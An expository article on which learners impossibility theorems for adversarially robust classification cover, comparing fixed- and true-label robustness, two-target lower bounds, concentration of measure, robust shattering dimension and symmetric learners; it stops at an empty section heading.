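# Which learning algorithms do impossibility theorems for adversarially robust learning cover?

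## What an impossibility theorem about robust learning claims

In machine-learning theory, adversarially robust learning is the study of how a computer can learn from examples to classify inputs correctly even when an adversary alters them slightly. Noise too faint for the eye to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and so can a few stickers on a traffic sign. Researchers have tried for over a decade to train classifiers that resist such changes, with partial success. Theorists have also proved impossibility theorems, which show that no learner of some specified kind can produce a robust classifier. How much such a theorem implies about a real system depends largely on which kind of learner it covers.

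### The setting

Each input x (an image, a string of bits, a point on a line) has a label, 0 or 1. The target is the function that gives the true labels. The training sample consists of m labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution. A learner is a rule, possibly randomised, that maps a training sample to a classifier. It includes the whole training procedure, with the choice of architecture and the random starting weights, but not the trained network that results.

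Theorists measure a learner against a hypothesis class, a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all neural networks of a given shape. They usually measure the size of a class by its VC dimension, d, which is the number of points in the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier on a line labels points 1 from some point t upwards and 0 below it. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Without an adversary, a class is learnable from a finite sample exactly when d is finite.

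The adversary enters through the perturbation set U(x), the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x at test time. For images, U(x) is often the set of pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines the robust risk of a classifier h as

R(h) = the probability, over a random test example (x, y), that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y.

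A single bad z is enough to lose the whole example. When U(x) contains only x itself, robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

In the realizable case, some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk, and the learner must get its robust risk below any chosen ε. The agnostic case drops that assumption, and the learner only has to get its robust risk within ε of the lowest in the class. In both cases, the learner may fail with some small probability δ, since a sample can be unlucky. A class is robustly learnable if, for each ε and δ, a single sample size suffices for every distribution.

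### Two notions of robustness

The formula above compares h(z) with y, the label of the original x. This is fixed-label robustness, which requires h to give every point of U(x) the label of x. True-label robustness instead requires h to give each point z of U(x) the label that the target gives z. The names vary. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the two risks "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call them corrupted-instance and error-region risk, and list a third notion that compares h(z) with h(x) without using the true label.

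If perturbations are so small that they never change the true label, the fixed-label and true-label notions coincide. Near a boundary they do not. Let the target on the line answer 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and let the adversary move any input by up to 1. Suppose the test input is x = 0.5, with label 1. The adversary can move it to z = −0.3, where the target answers 0. Fixed-label robustness requires the classifier to answer 1 at −0.3, and true-label robustness requires 0. If the distribution puts all its weight on x = 0.5, the two measures rank classifiers in opposite order:

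| Classifier | Fixed-label robust risk | True-label robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1 | 0 |
| "Always answer 1" | 0 | 1 |

A less contrived distribution gives a similar result. If the inputs are spread uniformly from −4 to 4, the target has a fixed-label risk of 1/4, because the adversary can push any input between −1 and 1 across the boundary. No other classifier does better. Two inputs less than 2 apart share a perturbation, and if their labels differ, a classifier cannot give that shared point both labels. So among the inputs it classifies correctly under every perturbation, those labeled 0 must be at least 2 away from those labeled 1, and a gap of that width holds a quarter of the probability. (A classifier that is robustly correct on only one label has a risk of at least 1/2.) Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case, the parity functions, which output whether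 the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any chosen bit changes the label, so the target has a fixed-label risk of 1 if the adversary can flip even one bit.

Researchers keep the fixed-label definition mainly because it is practical, even though the target itself can score badly under it. One can compute the fixed-label loss on a training example from its label and the classifier alone, whereas the true-label loss requires the target's labels at points outside the sample. The fixed-label definition also makes sense in the agnostic case, where there may be no target. Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues nevertheless prefer the true-label definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) offers a compromise in which a perturbation counts as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged. Under that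 definition, neither classifier in the table makes an error at x = 0.5.

Under fixed-label robustness, a statement such as "robust risk cannot fall below 1/4" may be a fact about the task alone, as it is on the interval from −4 to 4. The realizable assumption excludes such tasks. Under true-label robustness, the target always has zero risk, so a perfect classifier exists and an impossibility result can only be about whether the learner finds it.

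### The order of the quantifiers

An impossibility theorem about learning concerns tasks on which a good classifier exists and the learner misses it. A task, here, is a distribution together with the true labels, and sometimes the hypothesis class as well. For a family F of learners, the general form is:

*For every learner in F and every sample size m, there is a task on which that learner, given m examples, fails.*

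A learner fails if its robust risk exceeds some constant with at least some constant probability. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves a theorem of this kind for learners that can access the hypothesis class only through a subroutine, the robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM), which returns the hypothesis with the fewest robust errors on whatever sample the learner supplies. Given d and m, Montasser constructs an input space, a perturbation set for each input, and a finite collection of classes of VC dimension d. For any learner, randomised or not, that calls RERM at most 2^(d+1) − 2 times (14 when d = 3), there is a class in the collection and a realizable distribution for which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. The class and distribution may depend on the learner, but the input space and perturbation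 sets are fixed beforehand.

The pattern is older than robust learning. The "no free lunch" theorem has the same form for ordinary classification, and Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised a textbook version of it for a proof checker. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves a version for samples no larger than half the VC dimension, and the proof shows where the order of the quantifiers comes from:

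1. Take 2m inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and toss a coin for each label.
2. The sample reveals at most m of the labels. On the remaining inputs, at least half of the total, the learner can only guess and is wrong half the time, so its error averages at least 1/4.
3. If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, some particular labelling gives this learner an expected error of at least 1/4. That labelling is the hard task. A short calculation then gives an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

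The labelling that emerges in the third step depends on the learner and on m. A different learner, or the same learner with a larger sample, may learn that labelling easily. As Sutherland points out, there need not be any single distribution on which a given learner keeps failing however large the sample grows.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the dependence on the sample size m. The class of all measurable functions on an infinite space has infinite VC dimension, so no sample size works for every distribution and the class is not learnable in the usual sense. Yet under mild conditions, there is a single learner whose error tends to zero on every realizable distribution. Both results hold because the hard distribution can change as the sample grows.

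Some theorems do close this gap. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on the training data rather than on test inputs. It shows that each learner has a fixed distribution on which the adversary can force a large excess error at infinitely many sample sizes. The proof starts from a finite set of distributions that contains a hard one for every sample size. Because the set is finite, at least one of its distributions must be hard at infinitely many sample sizes, though which one depends on the learner.

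### The learner that is always right

A stronger form reverses the order and names the task in advance:

*There is a task on which every learner in F fails.*

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) study exact learning, where the classifier must be correct on every input. (In the terms above, this is true-label robustness against an adversary who may substitute any input for any other.) They prove a theorem of the general form but call it weak, because it doesn't show how a specific learner fares on a specific problem. Someone who wants a system that reasons well in natural language needs one learner to succeed at that task, and has little interest in whether it fails at some other task.

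For unrestricted learners, however, the named-task form is false for every task. If the task has target c, one such learner ignores its training data and always outputs c, which has zero true-label risk. In the realizable fixed-label case, a learner can instead always output a hypothesis with zero robust risk, and in the agnostic case, one whose robust risk is arbitrarily close to the best. Each of these learners meets the goal without any training examples.

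A learner is any rule from samples to classifiers, so this one qualifies even though nobody could build it without already knowing the answer. The rule can also use the data. For example, a learner could pick a hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample and break ties in favor of c whenever c is among the tied hypotheses. In ordinary learning, this method has the usual guarantees for any class of finite VC dimension that contains c. When c is the target, it makes no errors on the sample, so the learner always returns c, which is correct.

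So each hard task in a theorem that covers all learners can be solved by some learner. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents the no-free-lunch results as showing that every algorithm is inadequate in some situations, and that in those situations another algorithm is adequate. However, a probability distribution over tasks can defeat every learner on average, and the coin tosses in Sutherland's proof define such a distribution.

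### Three questions for any restriction

Whether the named-task form holds can depend on the family of learners. If the family has only one learner, the two forms are equivalent because the order of the quantifiers no longer matters. The named-task form is false for the family of all learners. The useful theorems cover families between these extremes, large enough to contain learners that people use and small enough to exclude the one that is always right on the named task.

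A theorem about a smaller family of learners is weaker than a theorem that reaches the same conclusion about all learners. Restricting the family is useful only when it supports a conclusion that the larger family would not. This suggests three questions to ask about any restriction.

If a learner outside the restriction succeeds, the difficulty comes from the restriction, and the remedy may be to change the learner. For example, earlier work exhibited a class of VC dimension 1, with suitable perturbation sets, that no proper learner (one that must output a member of the class) can robustly learn. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d. In the realizable case, the number of examples they need is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which is what ordinary learning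 needs without an adversary, up to a constant factor. If every learner outside the restriction also fails, the restriction makes no difference, and it is worth looking for a proof without it.

Restricting the learners that a theorem covers can strengthen its conclusion. The largest possible gain is to show failure on a task named in advance, rather than on some task that may depend on the learner, but not every restriction makes this possible. Properness doesn't in the realizable case, because a proper learner can ignore its data and always output the member of the class that has zero robust risk on the named task. Label symmetry excludes that learner because it requires that flipping all the training labels flip all the predictions. Restrictions can also bring smaller gains, such as a failure that persists at larger sample sizes.

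Whether learners in use satisfy the restriction depends on details of the training procedure. According to György and colleagues, multilayer perceptrons (plain feed-forward networks) trained by gradient methods treat all input positions alike, and they have label symmetry if the random starting weights of the last layer come from a distribution symmetric about zero. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have label symmetry when trained by gradient descent on a two-label problem, but they do not treat all input positions alike. A theorem that assumes both properties therefore covers perceptrons that meet this starting-weight condition but not transformers.

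## Theorems that cover every learner

A theorem with no restriction on the learner applies to every training procedure, including ones not yet invented. Such a theorem cannot rely on a single hard task fixed in advance, because some learner is always right on that task. Most of the known results instead use a pair of tasks that can produce exactly the same training data.

### Two targets, one training sample

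Suppose that two targets, c₁ and c₂, agree everywhere except on a region D, and that a random input falls in D with probability p. With probability (1 − p)^m, none of the m training inputs falls in D, and the training sample is then the same for both targets. A deterministic learner given this sample returns the same classifier in both cases, and that classifier cannot equal both targets. A randomised learner's output has the same distribution in both cases, so its probabilities of returning c₁ and c₂ add up to at most 1.

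György and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about exact learning. Fix a distribution of inputs and a class of possible targets, and let p be the smallest probability with which two of those targets disagree. Given m examples, with m below 1/(2p), every learner fails to identify at least one target in the class with probability at least 1/4. If c₁ and c₂ are two targets that disagree with probability p, the learner's failure probabilities on them add up to at least (1 − p)^m, which is at least 1 − mp and so exceeds 1/2. One of the two is therefore at least 1/4. For a finite class, a known upper bound on the number of examples needed matches this lower bound up to a factor of the logarithm of the number of targets.

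In the simplest example, the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. One target always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on the all-zeros string and 0 on the rest. A learner needs on the order of 2^n examples to tell them apart. This example is slightly unfair because the learner almost never sees the label 1, so György and colleagues give a second one in which both labels are common. Each string is read as two numbers of n/2 bits. The target c₁ answers 1 when the left number is at least as large as the right one, and c₂ answers 1 only when it is strictly larger. The targets disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which has probability 2^(−n/2). For n = 100, the theorem implies that a learner needs more than 500 trillion examples. Both targets are nevertheless linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a cutoff, and every string can appear as an input.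 Ordinary learning needs only about n² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the error rate below 1/n.

### From exact to robust learning

Most adversaries can make only small changes to an input, so robustness usually requires less than exact learning. The two-target argument still gives a bound for true-label robustness. The general form below was derived for this comparison and is not a theorem from the literature, though its second step is a lemma of Gourdeau and colleagues. Let q be the probability that the perturbation set U(x) of a random test input x contains a point of D.

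1. With probability (1 − p)^m the sample misses D, and the learner returns the same classifier h for both targets.
2. Take a test input x with some z in both U(x) and D. Since c₁(z) and c₂(z) differ, h(z) is wrong for one of the targets, and x counts towards the robust risk on that target.
3. The robust risks of h on the two targets therefore add up to at least q. Averaged over all samples, they add up to at least q(1 − p)^m.

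The expected robust risk is therefore at least q(1 − p)^m / 2 on one of the two targets. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, q is 1 and the bound reduces to the one for exact learning.

The bound is large when random inputs rarely fall in D but the adversary can reach D from many of them. In the example with two 50-bit numbers, an adversary who can flip one bit reaches D only if the numbers differ in at most one place, so q is only 51 × 2^(−50). An adversary who can flip 25 of the 100 bits reaches D from about 56% of inputs, while p is still 2^(−50). Every learner then has an expected robust risk of at least 0.27 on one of the targets, even with a trillion examples.

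Proving a theorem that covers every learner therefore requires a reason for q to be much larger than p. Gourdeau and colleagues mostly create this gap by choosing the distribution.

### Choosing the distribution

A dictator is a function that copies one bit of its input. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and let the distribution contain only strings whose first two bits are equal. The two functions agree on all of these strings, so either would be a perfect answer without an adversary, and no training example can separate them, which gives p = 0. Flipping either of the first two bits makes them disagree, so q = 1. The expected robust risks therefore add up to at least 1 at every sample size, and Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that no amount of data makes the dictators robustly learnable, even against an adversary that flips a single bit.

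That distribution leaves out half of all strings, but the impossibility doesn't depend on this, because the paper's general theorem uses a distribution that leaves out none. A class is called trivial if it has at most two functions and those differ on every input. For every other class, no learner that uses a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ can achieve robustness to one flipped bit on all distributions.

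The proof begins with two functions in the class that agree on one string and disagree on another. If the first string is changed into the second one bit at a time, at some step the functions go from agreeing on a string z to disagreeing on its neighbour. The proof then uses a distribution in which each bit that matters to either function matches z with probability 1 − η, independently, and the other bits are fair coin tosses. Every string can occur, but if η is tiny, almost every input matches z on all the bits that matter. On those inputs the functions agree, but flipping one bit makes them disagree. In the notation above, the expected robust risks add up to at least 1 − n(m + 1)η. With n = 100, a million examples and η = 10^(−10), this bound is 0.99.

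The theorem covers every learner that gets its information only from randomly drawn labelled examples, however much computing time it uses. A learner that could also ask for the label of a string of its choice could tell the two dictators apart by asking about one string that starts with 1, 0. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that such questions also make it possible to learn monotone conjunctions exactly. These are functions that output 1 when all of certain chosen bits are 1.

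Monotone conjunctions don't require a specially built distribution if the adversary is stronger. Under the uniform distribution, two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no bit in common, each output 1 with probability 2^(−40). The labels in a sample of a billion examples are therefore almost certainly all 0, whichever conjunction is the target. But in about 56% of all inputs, at least 20 of the second conjunction's bits are already 1. An adversary who can flip 20 bits can set the rest to 1, which makes the second conjunction output 1 while the first almost always still outputs 0. The adversary can also choose to switch on the first conjunction instead, so q is about 0.81.

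Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the uniform distribution, no learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions from polynomially many examples if the number of bits an adversary may flip grows faster than log n. If that number grows no faster than log n, a textbook algorithm succeeds. It starts with the conjunction of all n bits and drops every bit that is 0 in some example labelled 1. The algorithm recovers short conjunctions exactly, and flipping so few bits can rarely make a long one true.

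### How small errors grow

Even on the uniform distribution, q can far exceed p, because in high dimensions a small region lies close to most of the space, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Diochnos and colleagues applied it to true-label robustness in 2018. For any target on n-bit strings and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them, if n is large, an adversary who can flip 1.17√n bits raises the error rate to 50%, and one who can flip 2.34√n bits raises it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips. Under a slightly weaker bound that holds for every n, √(n ln(1/μ)/2) flips raise an error rate of μ to at least 1/2.

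The proof uses the error region, the set of strings on which the classifier and target disagree. With r flips, the adversary can move any string within distance r of this region into it, so the robust risk is the probability of the region enlarged to include those strings. An isoperimetric inequality gives the least amount by which a set of a given size can grow when enlarged this way. Hamming balls, which contain all strings within a given number of flips of a central one, grow the least, just as a disc has the shortest boundary for its area in the plane.

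We therefore only need to see how fast a ball grows. The ball around the all-zeros string consists of the strings with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For the ball to hold 1% of all strings, k must be about 2.33 standard deviations below the average, or roughly n/2 − 1.17√n. Another 1.17√n flips extend the ball to strings with n/2 ones, so that it holds half of all strings.

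The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. The target itself makes none, so its robust risk is zero however many bits the adversary flips. A classifier that errs on a single string is nearly as safe, since the adversary must be able to flip about half the bits to reach that string from half of the space. With a more realistic budget of 500 flips in 10,000 bits, the adversary can raise the robust risk to at least 1/2 unless the ordinary error rate is below about 2 × 10^(−22). The theorem leaves open whether a learner has to return a classifier that errs.

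Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, close that gap with the two-target argument. For a learner with m examples, they pick two targets that disagree with probability at most 1/(100m), but not much less. With probability at least 0.99, the sample misses the region where the targets disagree, and the learner must be wrong on at least half of that region for one of them. So for some target, with probability above 0.49, the learner's ordinary error rate is of order 1/m. Concentration then expands this small error into a large one.

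More data helps little, because the number of bit flips an adversary needs grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. Conjunctions are suitable pairs of targets on the uniform distribution, since adding one bit to a conjunction of k − 1 bits changes its answer with probability 2^(−k). With such a pair, a learner given m examples has an error rate of at least 1/(400m). For inputs of n = 10,000 bits and a million examples, the 2018 formula then shows that 315 flips are enough to bring the robust risk to 1/2. With a billion examples, the adversary needs 366.

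The same relation also gives a lower bound on the sample size. Diochnos and colleagues show that if the adversary may change an input by ρn, where ρ shrinks as n grows, every learner needs at least 2^(Cρ²n) examples for some constant C > 0. The bound assumes a distribution with strong concentration, such as a Gaussian, the uniform distribution on a sphere, or independent bits. It also assumes that the class contains pairs of targets at every scale of disagreement, down to an exponentially small one. Half-spaces (linear classifiers) satisfy this second condition, although a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them without an adversary.

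For half-spaces, each learner has many bad targets, not just one, because at least half of all half-spaces are hard for it. The proof draws the pair at random so that each member, taken alone, is a uniformly random half-space. At least one member of every pair is hard for the learner, so a uniformly random half-space is hard with probability at least one half.

### Perfect classifiers and real images

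The results on error regions have nothing to say about a perfect classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a bound by Shafahi and colleagues that does cover one. The inputs lie in the n-dimensional unit cube, as images do if each pixel value is between 0 and 1. An adversary wins if a perturbation changes the classifier's own answer, whatever the true label. Consider a class of images whose probability density never exceeds U, and a classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random member of the class is either already misclassified or within distance ε of an input with a different answer, with probability at least

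1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Suppose there are ten classes, each spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, so that U = 10. A perturbation of length 1 then succeeds on at least 93% of inputs. This perturbation is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which has length √n, or 100 when n is 10,000. No learner can avoid this vulnerability, and the true labelling has it too, so it comes from the task rather than the learner.

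Whether images form such a task depends on U. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. The density inside such a small set is very high, so the bound becomes useless. Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

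Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around each class and computed λ, the rate at which the box's volume, e^(−λn), shrinks with n. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. At the larger size, n is 27,648 and the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 160, close to the cube's diagonal of 166. The estimate is rough, because most of the seed images were altered copies of 300 originals per class. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to be above zero for a perturbation of length 3.

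The premise fails for these images, but the attacks still work. The same researchers trained 192 networks on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and measured the perturbation needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The mean squared change per pixel fell as resolution rose. For one network trained to resist attacks on the seed images, it fell about thirtyfold, from 6.67 × 10^(−4) to 2.19 × 10^(−5). They conclude that higher resolution makes attacks easier, but this depends on measuring the change per pixel. The number of pixels rose 39-fold over the same range, so the total length of the perturbation, which is the ε of the bound, rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2.

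The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the data, or the design of the networks. If it is the design, the explanation won't come from a theorem that covers every learner.

### Fixed-label robustness and shattering

The sample-size bounds above all use true-label robustness. Under fixed-label robustness, the two-target argument gives only a weak bound in the realizable case. Suppose that c₁ and c₂ both have zero robust risk on the same distribution of inputs. Then each is constant on U(x) for almost every x. If they disagree at some z in U(x), they also disagree at x, so x lies in D. Hence q = p, and the bound q(1 − p)^m stays below 1/(m + 1) for every p. A rare region of disagreement therefore no longer forces a large robust risk, and a lower bound that stays large as m grows needs many points of disagreement at once.

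Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, count such points with the robust shattering dimension. It is the largest k for which there are k points x₁, …, x_k with two properties:

- Each xᵢ is a possible perturbation of two inputs, zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻, which may coincide.
- For every way of choosing a sign for each i, some hypothesis in the class answers 1 on all of U(zᵢ⁺) wherever the sign is plus, and 0 on all of U(zᵢ⁻) wherever it is minus.

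Every learner fails when the dimension is large, for the same reason as in the no-free-lunch proof. Suppose a coin toss for each i decides whether zᵢ⁺ (with label 1) or zᵢ⁻ (with label 0) belongs to the task, and the k chosen inputs are equally likely. The second property guarantees that some hypothesis has zero robust risk. A learner with at most k/2 examples must guess the outcome of at least half of the tosses. The adversary can replace each chosen input by xᵢ, so each wrong guess makes the learner misclassify that input under attack, and its expected robust risk is again at least 1/4.

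Montasser and colleagues prove, more sharply, that every learner needs at least a constant times (k + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, ε² replaces ε. Both bounds hold for every class and every choice of perturbation sets, so no method can robustly learn a class with infinite robust shattering dimension. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) restate the condition and construct a class that no learner can robustly learn to a risk below 1/2. On the same class, a learner can reach zero ordinary error and be robust on half of the distribution.

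The robust shattering dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, and it can be far smaller. For instance, if the class contains all functions on an infinite set and the adversary can replace any input with any other, the VC dimension is infinite. But only a constant function can have zero robust risk, so a single example is enough to determine which constant to choose, and the robust shattering dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension is therefore sufficient but not necessary for robust learning.

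Montasser and colleagues left open whether a finite robust shattering dimension is enough for robust learnability. They ruled out a simpler candidate, a dimension that requires the class to label whole perturbation sets U(xᵢ) in every possible way, by finding a class for which it is 0 but which is not robustly learnable. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, reported a conjecture that a finite robust shattering dimension is not enough, with no proof so far. They settled a related case in which the learner must be a computable procedure, showing that finiteness of a computable version of the dimension is necessary but not sufficient. A dimension that exactly characterises robust learnability has existed since 2022, but, as *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes, its definition uses a graph that may have infinitely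 many vertices and edges.

### The cost of covering every learner

Two of these results, the growth of error regions on the uniform distribution and the bound by Shafahi and colleagues, hold for a task fixed in advance. Both are about classifiers and apply to a learner only through the classifier it returns. But the first assumes that the classifier already makes errors, and the second assumes spread-out data and a definition of robustness that even a perfect classifier can fail to meet.

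The theorems about learners don't need those premises, but they do need at least two candidate targets, and which one is hard depends on the learner. A learner that ignores its data and always copies the first bit has zero robust risk on the first dictator at every sample size, and fails only on the second. The result on half-spaces has the same limit, since different learners may fail on different halves of the class. The theorems also need a distribution built around the two targets, an adversary with a large enough budget, or a class rich enough to shatter many points. György and colleagues prove failure on one given target by restricting their theorem to symmetric learners, which fail equally often on a target and on its transformed versions.

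## Symmetric learners and failure on a single task

A learner that always answers with the first bit does well on the first dictator because it favours that bit before seeing any data. A learner with no such preference does equally well on both dictators, so if it fails on either, it fails on the first. Symmetry conditions define this lack of preference precisely, so an impossibility theorem can specify the hard task in advance.

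### What symmetry requires of a learner

Let A(D) be the classifier that the learner A returns for the training sample D. The learner has label symmetry if flipping every label in D flips every prediction of A(D). For example, suppose we train a label-symmetric learner on email labeled 1 for spam and 0 for other mail, and the resulting filter outputs 1 for some message. If we swap the labels and retrain, the new filter outputs 0 for that message.

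Variable symmetry is the corresponding condition for the order of the input coordinates. If the trainer swaps the first two bits of every training string, a learner that used to return "copy the first bit" must now return "copy the second bit".

György and colleagues cover both conditions with one definition. Let G be a group of transformations, each of which may rearrange the inputs, change the labels, or do both. For a transformation g, let gD be the sample after g has acted on every example. Let gh be the function h after the same change, so that gh labels gD correctly whenever h labels D correctly. The learner is G-symmetric if

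A(gD) = gA(D) for every g in G and every sample D.

In other words, transforming the data before training gives the same result as transforming the classifier afterwards. A randomised learner rarely returns the same classifier twice, so its two results only need to have the same probability distribution.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new string the label of the closest training string, has both symmetries if it breaks ties at random. A rule that defaults to 0 lacks label symmetry, and one that gives priority to low-numbered bits lacks variable symmetry.

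The symmetry condition applies to the learner, and the classifiers it returns need not be symmetric. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) illustrates this with fully connected networks. Rotating the input to such a network generally changes its output. But training the network by stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights is rotation-symmetric, because rotated training data lead to a correspondingly rotated classifier.

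### From one of two targets to a given target

The theorem of György and colleagues for symmetric learners is about exact learning. With one correction, explained below, it reads:

*Let A be a G-symmetric learner, and let the input distribution be the same after any transformation in G. Let p be the smallest probability with which the target h disagrees with a transformed version gh, over all g for which gh differs from h. Given fewer than 1/(2p) examples, A fails to return h with probability at least 1/4.*

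The proof adds one idea to the two-target argument:

1. Draw a sample D labelled by h and apply g to it. Since g preserves the input distribution, gD has the same distribution as a sample labelled by gh.
2. Given gD, the learner returns gA(D), which equals gh exactly when A(D) equals h. The learner therefore fails equally often on h and on gh.
3. By the two-target argument, the two failure probabilities add up to more than 1/2 when there are fewer than 1/(2p) examples. Since they are equal, each exceeds 1/4.

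The equality in the second step is older than this theorem, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà credit it to a 2004 paper by Ng. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves it for the expected loss of rotation-symmetric learners and concludes that such a learner can do no better on a given problem than the best possible learner does when the problem is rotated at random.

For a finite group, the converse also holds. Any learner becomes symmetric if we apply a random g to the data, train, and undo g on the resulting classifier. The new learner fails on the target h exactly as often as the original learner fails on average over the transformed targets. So the lowest failure rate a symmetric learner can reach on h equals the lowest average failure rate any learner can reach over the transformed targets.

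The symmetry argument applies to computational hardness as well as to a shortage of examples. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider the sum, modulo 8, of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. Fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights, trained by stochastic gradient descent, are symmetric under changing the signs of any of the inputs. So if they could learn this sum from noisy examples in polynomial time, they could also learn it after an unknown pattern of sign changes. A standard cryptographic assumption rules that out. A network built to compute the sum would have zero error without any training.

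Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, applies the same idea to the Möbius function, which is 0 for integers divisible by a square larger than 1. For other integers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. The learner sees an integer's remainders modulo many primes, or its digits in a prime base, with each value encoded as a point on a circle. The learner is a fully connected network of any depth and width, trained by noisy gradient descent with polynomially many steps and polynomial precision. The probability that such a network predicts noticeably better than the constant 0 shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of inputs.

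In the same paper, Pozdnyakov shows that learning a random function f that has values ±1 and satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b) takes exponential resources on average, whether or not the learner is symmetric. But the proof for the Möbius function alone assumes that the learner is symmetric under rotations of the circles. Pozdnyakov lists breaking that symmetry as one way around the theorem, but doubts that any method will learn the function in a meaningful sense.

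### Transformations that leave the target unchanged

The theorem of György and colleagues is false as printed, because it takes the smallest disagreement over every g except the identity, including any g that leaves h unchanged. For example, let h be the majority function on an odd number of bits, which is 1 when more than half of them are 1. Reordering the bits never changes the majority, so the smallest disagreement, p, would be 0, and the theorem would imply failure at every sample size.

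A learner that ignores its data and always returns the majority function is a counterexample to the theorem. It has variable symmetry, since A(gD) and gA(D) are both the majority function for every reordering g, and it never fails when the target is the majority function. The error is in the third step of the proof, where the two-target argument needs two different targets but gh and h can be the same. Restricting the minimum to those g for which gh differs from h repairs the theorem. The repaired theorem does not apply to the majority function under variable symmetry, because every reordering leaves that function unchanged.

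### Comparing two numbers

György and colleagues apply the theorem to their example with two random numbers of n/2 bits each, with "left is at least right" as the target. Swapping the two halves turns this target into "right is at least left". Flipping the labels then gives "left is greater than right", which is the other target in that example, so p is 2^(−n/2). A learner with both symmetries therefore needs at least 2^(n/2 − 1) examples to return the original target reliably. Under the earlier theorem, a learner could succeed on this target if it failed on the other one.

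The table below lists other transformations of the same target. Each row needs only the symmetries named in it.

| Transformation | Symmetry used | Probability of disagreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels | Label | 1 |
| Swap the halves | Variable | 1 − 2^(−n/2) |
| Swap the halves and flip the labels | Variable and label | 2^(−n/2) |
| Swap the lowest bit of the left number with that of the right | Variable | 2^(−n/2) |
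| Swap the two lowest bits of the left number | Variable | 2^(−n/2 − 1) |

The fourth row shows that label symmetry is unnecessary here. Swapping the two lowest bits matters only if those bits differ and all the higher bits of the two numbers agree, which again has probability 2^(−n/2). The last row gives a slightly better result of 2^(n/2) examples, the figure that György and colleagues state. For n = 100, this is about 1.1 quadrillion.

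With label symmetry alone, the theorem covers only learners with no training data, because the target and its flipped version disagree on every input, so p = 1. Another proof could not do much better. For any target h, a learner can return whichever of h and its flipped version agrees with more of the training labels, tossing a coin if they tie. This learner has label symmetry and needs only one example to return h. Label symmetry therefore excludes a learner that always returns h, but not one that has h built in up to a swap of the two labels.

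Label symmetry can still matter in combination with another symmetry. György and colleagues say that a similar result holds for transformers, which lack variable symmetry but treat the symbols of the input alphabet alike. They don't give the argument, but exchanging all 0s and 1s in the input works. This reverses the order of the two numbers, so the target becomes "right is at least left", which disagrees with the original on almost every input. Flipping the labels as well gives "left is greater than right", with p = 2^(−n/2), so the bound for this pair of symmetries depends on label symmetry.

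The correction to the theorem also matters when 0s and 1s are interchangeable. If a learner's only symmetries are reorderings of the bits, with or without a label flip, the printed theorem gives the right answer, because none of these except the identity leaves the target "left is at least right" unchanged. But exchanging all 0s and 1s and then swapping the halves does leave it unchanged, so for a learner that has this symmetry too, the printed theorem would wrongly imply failure at every sample size.

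### More than two labels

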